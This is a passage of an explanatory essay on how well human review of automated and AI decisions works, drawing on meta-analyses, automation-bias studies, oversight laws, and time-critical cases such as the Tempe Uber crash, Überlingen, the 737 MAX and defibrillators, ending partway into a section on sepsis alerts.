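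The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as most human review does, and gained 0.19 on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may suit a partnership because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine.

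Most of these experiments predate widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. They did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, but only 171 results allowed that comparison, and without outliers the gap was 0.20. The old pattern has held in an almost entirely new set of studies. But both meta-analyses mix accuracy with other measures, such as speed and quality, so neither gives the share of errors that a reviewer catches.

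*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting the errors a human check could catch. In the study, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people without special expertise answered questions on general knowledge, long texts, science and deception. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 per cent, so even always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have added only about nine percentage points to the AI's score. Choosing by how confident each side was added 0.4 points, a gain the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

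Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts would probably have caught more errors. Their results for deception are more worrying for systems that pass only low-confidence cases to a person. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so many of its errors would go unreviewed in such a system.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

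Copenhagen's ambulance service has tested software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it suspects a cardiac arrest. An alert had no effect until the dispatcher agreed with it. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,242 flagged calls to two groups and showed dispatchers the alert in only one of them.

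The analysis covered 654 calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. They took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, even though the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they reached their own conclusion.

The software had flagged all 654 arrests, and dispatchers missed 54 of them across the two groups. But about four in five alerts were false. Acting on every alert would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The human check thus removed many false positives, but it missed some arrests and recognised others later than the software did. That trade-off might not be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances, since the total number of urgent dispatches would have risen by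 only 2.7 per cent. The trial measured recognition, though, not how many patients the faster response would have saved.

Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it can't rule out a small benefit. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and applied the lesson to calls without them. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who doubted one had only the call itself to judge by.

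Doctors have also failed to benefit from a capable system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to a language model and let others use only their normal resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 participants. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Doctors with access took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, so access to the model didn't slow them down.

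### Why reviewers miss errors

The dispatchers and doctors made too little use of good advice. Automation bias, or relying too much on an automated system, can instead make a reviewer follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because no alert appeared.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures show how far doctors will follow an AI they trust, but not how often a real product would mislead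 them.

More recent studies confirm the bias but differ widely on its size. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. After seeing an AI's estimate, they changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public abandoned their own first answer for wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Choosing reviewers well may therefore prevent many errors.

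A reviewer who follows most bad advice can still do some good if she resists the worst of it. But in an online experiment with 292 people who could adjust an algorithm's predictions, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that participants were less likely to intervene when the prediction was least accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another experiment, in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many review screens require that extra work, with one button to approve and a form to fill in for anything else.

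A reviewer should nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right, so high agreement doesn't prove automation bias. In Catalonia, staff who use a program called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Only 18 per cent of the program's positive predictions come true, but most of the predictions that staff accept may be negative ones, which could be much more reliable. An auditor would need to know how often staff agree with the program when it is wrong.

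Rare errors are hard to catch because people stop looking for them. Someone who checks 100 cases a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see an error about once every two working weeks. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are this rare. People who approve the actions of AI agents all day face a similar problem.

Time pressure may change the size of the mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave in to wrong advice about 7 per cent of the time with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics, so the study needs repeating.

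Reviewers also lack information, or have information that the system lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, discusses a study of 62 judges who had more information than the algorithm that advised them. Some judges picked out the relevant facts and made better decisions than the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss a hearing.

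### Why good automation leaves people less prepared

These problems are older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator must also watch the machine and step in when it fails.

Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

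Taking over from an automated process is harder still. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill to do it smoothly. They also forget how it behaves, since people recall best what they use often, and they don't know its current state. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do that. By then something has already gone wrong, and the situation probably calls for more skill than usual.

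Bainbridge's most basic objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, its operators have no obvious way to tell which decisions to reject. She called this "an impossible task". It is sometimes possible, since the better judges had access to facts that their algorithm ignored. But when a reviewer has only the information the system has and is worse at interpreting it, the arithmetic of the three systems applies.

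She concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending would offset some of the savings from automation. For example, a hospital whose software reads nearly every scan correctly would have to keep paying radiologists to read scans unaided, so that they could still recognise the software's rare mistakes.

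### What the laws assume

Most laws that require human review assume that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

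Green argues that hardly any evidence supports laws requiring meaningful human review. London police who checked matches from live face recognition judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges already had the authority to overrule the system, which laws on meaningful review require, and they often made decisions worse by using it.

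He also thinks the rules themselves cause harm. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The reviewer gives everyone a false sense of security, and nobody fixes the algorithm.

Green's evidence about what reviewers can do is mixed in one field, child protection. He notes that staff in one American county overrode many of their screening tool's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment on reports of child abuse and neglect, found that workers with an algorithm did better than workers without one. It also estimated that letting the algorithm decide alone would have led to larger disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and income, apparently without a greater reduction in harm to children. Review can therefore be worth having even where it adds little to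 average accuracy.

### Is better review the answer?

Defenders of human review can accept all this evidence and reply that it condemns bad review. Reviewers who are rushed, poorly informed or afraid to disagree will do badly, so organisations should give them time, information and support. The EDPS takes this position. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

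- The reviewer has the means to intervene and override the system.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- She is free to use her own judgement and overrule it.
- Her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to prevent harm rather than, for example, to meet a target.

Real workplaces often don't meet these conditions, sometimes for reasons that better software wouldn't fix. Advisers in Poland's job centres were formally allowed to change how an algorithm classified unemployed people, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's. They tended to put their company's interests first.

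Reviewers who meet these conditions can still be misled. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on invented cases and were free to reject its advice. Those given advice containing deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether training helps.

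Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight either. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, give evidence that any human check works, and then obtain public approval. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency. The reply about better review works only if someone has tested the improvement and the extra delay doesn't cancel its benefit.

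### Improvements and the time they take

*Explanations.* Showing reviewers the reasons for an output adds only the time to read them, but studies disagree on whether it helps. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) offers a possible reason. It cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A highlighted line in a contract makes checking that easy, which a paragraph of plausible reasoning may not do.

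Asking people to decide before they see the automated output is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt the habit of accepting what they see. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) reports that three such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did in an experiment with 199 people. But in a later experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, according to *AI Watchdog*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective methods frustrating.

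Deciding before seeing the system's answer is also slow, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. If she needs five minutes to decide unaided and one minute to check the system's answer, each review takes about six times as long as checking alone. The EDPS suggests this method for tasks that aren't time-sensitive.

Adding a second reviewer makes the review take about twice as long if the second person starts after the first has finished. If both work at the same time without seeing each other's answers, the review takes only as long as the slower reviewer needs. Either way the workload doubles, so the office needs twice the staff to keep its queue from growing.

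The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers matters as much as adding a second reviewer. The next table uses the system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and two reviewers who each correct 40 per cent of its errors and make 5 per cent of its right outputs wrong. The calculations treat the reviewers' mistakes as independent.

| Who can overturn an output | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change per 1,000 cases |
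|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Either of two reviewers | 64 | 88 | −24 |
| Two reviewers who agree | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Review catches the most errors, but also does the most harm, when either reviewer can object alone. Requiring both to object makes review useful again, although it lets 84 of the 100 errors through. The gain would be smaller in practice because a case that is difficult for one reviewer is also difficult for the other.

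*Planted test cases.* Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into an X-ray of a bag and tell the screener at once whether she found it. If one image in 50 is a test, her workload rises by 2 per cent. The method keeps people alert and shows who is missing things, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make reviewers seem better at finding natural errors than they are. Bainbridge also saw a danger that operators will stop trusting a system that seems to fail more often than it does.

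People can handle the parts of a task that the system does badly instead of checking everything. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI had separate tasks, though that is a correlation. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI split each question into about nine parts and passed a fifth of them to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 on graduate-level science. It didn't change on spotting deception, because the AI had divided up the topic of the conversation and none of the parts covered whether anyone was lying.

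An office that would rather drop the review for a kind of case also needs evidence. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb. If skipping review is acceptable when the system errs in less than a fraction q of cases, the office should first check about 3/q cases of that kind and find no errors. For a limit of 1 per cent, that means about 300 cases in a row without an error. The office can check them after the decisions take effect, so nobody has to wait.

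## What happens when a person has only seconds to decide?

Waymo's taxis could stand still while they waited for an operator during the San Francisco blackout, but a car heading for a pedestrian at 45 mph can't wait safely, and neither can an aircraft diving towards a hillside. An answer that arrives after ten seconds is too late to prevent either crash, however good the reviewer's judgement.

A person can help only if there is enough time for her to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, and for the machine to respond. Most of the times in the table come from Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005). The takeoff figure comes from Inagaki's earlier chapter on adaptive automation.

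| Danger | Time available |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching high ground, first caution | 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact |
| Aircraft approaching high ground, urgent warning | 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact |
| Two aircraft on a collision course | 15 to 35 seconds before they are closest |
| Car about to hit something | A few seconds |
| Engine failure during takeoff | 1 or 2 seconds to recognise it, decide and begin to stop |

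When pilots are warned of a possible collision with another aircraft, they can't spend all the time they have left thinking. The warning system is designed on the assumption that they will respond within 5 seconds. If the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, every 5 seconds of hesitation leaves them with about 125 feet less vertical distance from the other aircraft.

### A one-second pause in Tempe

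On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

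| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch, so it fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
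| 0.2 | The hold ends, and the software sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber told the investigators that it added the hold because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the one-second hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert her when the hold began, so she had to see the danger herself. The alarm came far too late for anyone to react to it.

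The aerospace professor Amy Pritchett criticises this kind of design in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. She says most autonomous systems can't detect their own limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for something to go wrong.

The hold was one of several causes, and the NTSB did not name it as the main one. The agency found that the operator had failed to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

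The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly and rarely checking the videos of its operators at work. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Uber's software braked hard only if that could prevent a collision, never just to make one less severe, and this design choice may have mattered as much as the hold. The software also limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits as soon as the emergency began would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35, so removing the hold alone probably would not have prevented the collision.

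The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's engineers had disabled during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the system on, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, it slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test by Thatcham Research also found that the system avoided a dummy or slowed the car substantially.

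So 1.4 seconds could be enough for a machine that brakes at once, but it is very little time for a person who must first look up and work out what is happening. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the hold with software that didn't brake for a crash it couldn't avoid, and had also removed the other protections. Uber later phased out the hold, let the software brake to soften a crash, kept Volvo's system on and put a second operator back in the car.

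### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate a way to avoid a collision, and each issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves.

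*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found that a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. His message took almost eight seconds. Just as he finished, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS issued a command to descend.

The Tupolev had already begun to descend. One of its pilots, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advice was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's captain had switched off his autopilot within two seconds of his own TCAS advice and was also descending.

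The controller had less information than the two machines. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning without his knowledge. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

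The controller also did not know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advice, once the radio frequency was free, and he missed the message. TCAS coordinates its advice to the two aircraft, so if one crew does the opposite, the other crew's correct response can add to the danger.

The BFU found the international and national rules on whether to follow TCAS or a controller incomplete and partly contradictory. Training guidance from 1997 already told pilots to follow TCAS, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, reminded governments in a letter of August 2002. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the responses to TCAS as recommendations.

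Überlingen was the second such case in eighteen months. In January 2001 two large airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew, after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and one crew manoeuvred against its advice. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) covers both accidents and explains why the agency tightened its procedures.

The new wording, in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), requires pilots to follow TCAS advice immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advice if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. They must also tell the controller about the advice as soon as their workload allows. British law also requires pilots to follow TCAS over a controller,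 in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

The reform left pilots in control, but they no longer had to decide, with about half a minute left, which of two authorities to believe. The reform depends on good advice, so engineers improved the advice too. A later version of TCAS addressed problems with advice that reverses direction partway through an encounter, according to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. The federation wants pilots trained to follow the advice even when they think they can see the other aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one.

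### Pulling up without the pilot

Unlike TCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter can help an unconscious pilot, because it flies the escape itself if the pilot doesn't respond. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

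The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014, and by 2019 its developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In 2016, a student blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but it was the system that pulled the jet up. Some of the eight pilots might have survived without it, but a pilot who is unconscious in a dive is unlikely to.

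Inagaki explains that the computer doesn't step in if the pilot pulls up hard enough in time. Pilots can also cancel a recovery by holding down a switch on the control stick. The engineers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery can still work. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

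An experiment by Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, supports that worry. Participants worked with automation that could take safety measures without letting them intervene. They continued to trust it when it was perfectly reliable, but their trust tended to fall when it was highly reliable and occasionally wrong. Trust also fell when participants disagreed with the automation and it was right.

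Inagaki argues that a machine may act without a new instruction in an emergency if the operator approved such life-saving actions beforehand. His example is an airliner that crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot correctly decided to climb, and immediately pulled up and applied full thrust. But he had forgotten that the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft, were still extended from the descent. An automatic mechanism could have helped him carry out this decision by retracting them, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

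### Who should decide during a takeoff?

If an engine fails during takeoff, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates for each flight from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Below V1, the pilot should stop. Once the aircraft reaches V1, it may no longer have enough runway to stop, so she should continue.

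The rule is simple, but applying it isn't. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false. Inagaki built a probability model of this decision on three assumptions:

- The sensor sometimes reports an engine failure that hasn't happened.
- The pilot may misread the situation, or hesitate because she can't tell whether the alert is right.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

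The model takes the alert as given and compares the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes as the aircraft accelerates. Suppose one alert in five is false and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot judges nine alerts in ten correctly and at once, but she hesitates over the tenth and stops about two seconds late. Stopping promptly for a real failure does no extra harm.

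| | Well below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping for a false alert | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of stopping late | 2 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

At low speed the pilot does better than the computer, because she recognises most false alerts and has time to hesitate. Just below V1, two seconds of hesitation could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the computer does better even though it is wrong more often than she hesitates. She would do better there only if she hesitated over fewer than one alert in fifty.

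Inagaki proved for his model that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances. A rule that always gives the decision to either the pilot or the computer is therefore wrong in some cases.

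He also looked for a way to keep the pilot in charge throughout. Cockpit displays show the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when she has very little time. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would save her that step. But when Inagaki and two colleagues tested better displays, people still decided less accurately than when authority could pass between them and the computer.

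As with the factory's pumps, the error rates would be hard to measure, because takeoff emergencies are so rare.

### When the automatic action is the emergency

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of software acting quickly on bad information. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

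On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered it more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

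The crew could have flipped two switches between the seats to disable the motor that MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the same faulty sensor was triggering a stall warning and misleading alerts about speed and altitude. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on a flight the day before, and that crew survived after a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, suggested using the switches.

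After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines about the switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail back with the hand wheel. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that, years before the first crash, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

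Automation can also defeat its pilots when its sensors work. Inagaki describes two crashes of Airbus aircraft in 1994:

- At Nagoya, a pilot who was about to land accidentally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He kept pushing the nose down without properly cancelling the order, and the autopilot pushed back harder until the aircraft stalled.
- At Toulouse, during a test flight, the autopilot had planned its climb while both engines were at full power. When the crew reduced one engine to simulate a failure, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold a climb rate that the aircraft could no longer reach. That mode had no limit on the nose angle. The captain disconnected it too late.

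### Sensors, limits and the power to cancel

| System | What it acted on | What it could do | How the crew could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft's position and a terrain map | Roll upright, pull up and return control | Hold a switch on the stick |
| Original MCAS | One sensor | Push the nose down again and again | Flip two switches, after working out the cause |
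| Autopilot at Nagoya | An accidental order from the pilot | Keep working against the pilot | Follow a procedure to cancel the mode |
| Autopilot at Toulouse | A climb plan that was out of date | Raise the nose without limit | Disconnect the autopilot |

Sensors have to be extremely reliable when the emergency is rare. Suppose an aircraft needs an automatic rescue once in a million flying hours, and a faulty sensor triggers a needless one once in 100,000 hours. Ten of every eleven rescues would be false. Requiring two independent sensors to agree removes most of these, but it leaves the aircraft unprotected when either sensor fails. This is worthwhile if a false rescue is more dangerous than flying without the system, as it was on the 737 MAX.

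The harm a false rescue does depends on the limits placed on the action. A needless pull-up in an F-16 is unpleasant and may spoil an exercise, but it ends within seconds and leaves the aircraft higher. A single MCAS command was also fairly small, but repeated commands were dangerous because each one started from wherever the last had left the tail.

All four systems had some way for the crew to stop them, so an off switch isn't enough. The pilot has to recognise that the machine is wrong, remember how to stop it and do so while the aircraft can still recover. An F-16 pilot who is awake already knows whether he is about to hit a mountain, but the Lion Air crew had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault with several alarms sounding. The US military's exception for defences against time-critical attacks also relies on the human supervisor being able to recognise an error and stop the system in time.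 Some actions can't be cancelled at all, which is why the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 required a person's judgement even though there were only minutes to decide.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, changed all three features. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it pushes the nose down only as far as the pilots can reverse by pulling back on the control column.

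## What does waiting for a person cost in medicine and public benefits?

In hospitals and benefit offices, the harm from waiting builds up over anything from minutes to years.

| Setting | What waits | Harm that builds up | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | An electric shock to the heart | Damage to the heart and brain, then death | Minutes |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Antibiotics and other treatment | Organ failure and death | Hours |
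| Diabetic eye disease | Diagnosis and referral | Loss of sight | Months to years |
| Treatment that needs an insurer's approval | The treatment | Worsening illness, or patients giving up | Days to weeks |
| US disability benefits | Income | Debt and hardship | Months to years |

To measure the harm that human review adds, researchers would need a randomized trial in which one working automated system acts immediately for some people and waits for a person's approval for others. A trial in Rwanda came close to this. Most other studies compare a machine with a different route to care, or measure delays in offices where people make every decision.

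### Defibrillators

In many cardiac arrests the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. An electric shock can stop it but doesn't help with some other rhythms, such as a flat line, so the heart's electrical trace has to be checked first. An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the trace and tells a bystander or police officer whether to give a shock, so the patient doesn't have to wait for an ambulance crew to give it.

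*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed collapse with ventricular fibrillation. Of those who got a first shock within six minutes of the emergency call, 70 per cent survived to leave hospital, compared with 33 per cent of those who waited ten minutes or more. After adjustment for age, sex, location, time of day and earlier resuscitation, each extra minute was associated with a 6 per cent lower chance of survival, for example 47 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

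Delaying shocks at random would be unethical, so this evidence is observational, and patients whom rescuers reach late may differ in ways the adjustment missed. But the study also recorded the heart rhythm five seconds after the first shock, before later care could make a difference. The shock stopped the fibrillation in 94 per cent of patients who got it within six minutes and in 75 per cent of those who waited more than 16. Experiments on animal hearts suggest this is because fibrillation uses up the heart muscle's energy. The evidence that delay kills is therefore strong, even if the true loss per minute isn't exactly 6 per cent.

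AEDs make few errors. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) examined 285 cardiac arrests that the Paris fire brigade had treated with one model. The device recommended a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of fibrillation (94.9 per cent) and wrongly recommended a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The study included only patients for whom the first analysis recommended a shock, so the figures leave out any fibrillation that the device missed on that analysis.

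This defibrillator model checks its own detections. After a shock, it analyses the heart rhythm while rescuers are pressing on the chest, which distorts the trace. If it detects fibrillation, it prompts them to stop and analyses the clean trace for five seconds. In the Paris cases, the second analysis rejected 114 of 117 false alarms and wrongly rejected 6 of 380 correct detections. A needless check typically interrupted compressions for 10 seconds.

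A human expert who checked the trace remotely would have to be almost as fast as the defibrillator. Suppose the device misses 5 per cent of fibrillations, every miss is fatal, and the expert catches them all. If each minute of waiting reduces the number of survivors by 6 per cent, the review saves lives overall only if it takes less than 50 seconds. In practice the device analyses the rhythm again within a minute or two, so a miss usually delays the shock instead of preventing it. Sparing one patient in 20 a delay of one to two minutes justifies a wait of at most three to six seconds for every patient.

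Expert judgement may help more when the patient is a child. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, the defibrillators missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly recommended a shock for 3 of 1,515 that did not. Seven of the nine misses came from two unusual types of rhythm, which made up only 12 of the 85. A clinician already beside the child could look for those two types without delaying shocks for the other rhythms.

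AEDs do keep a person involved. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* explains that an automated device only advises a shock, which the operator then delivers, whereas a fully automatic one delivers the shock itself. A passer-by who presses the button usually can't read a heart trace, but she can make sure that nobody is touching the patient. That takes a few seconds, and the device can't check it.

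### Sepsis alerts

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitors hospital records and alerts staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. A clinician then assesses the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert. If nobody was already treating the patient for sepsis, treatment waits for that assessment.

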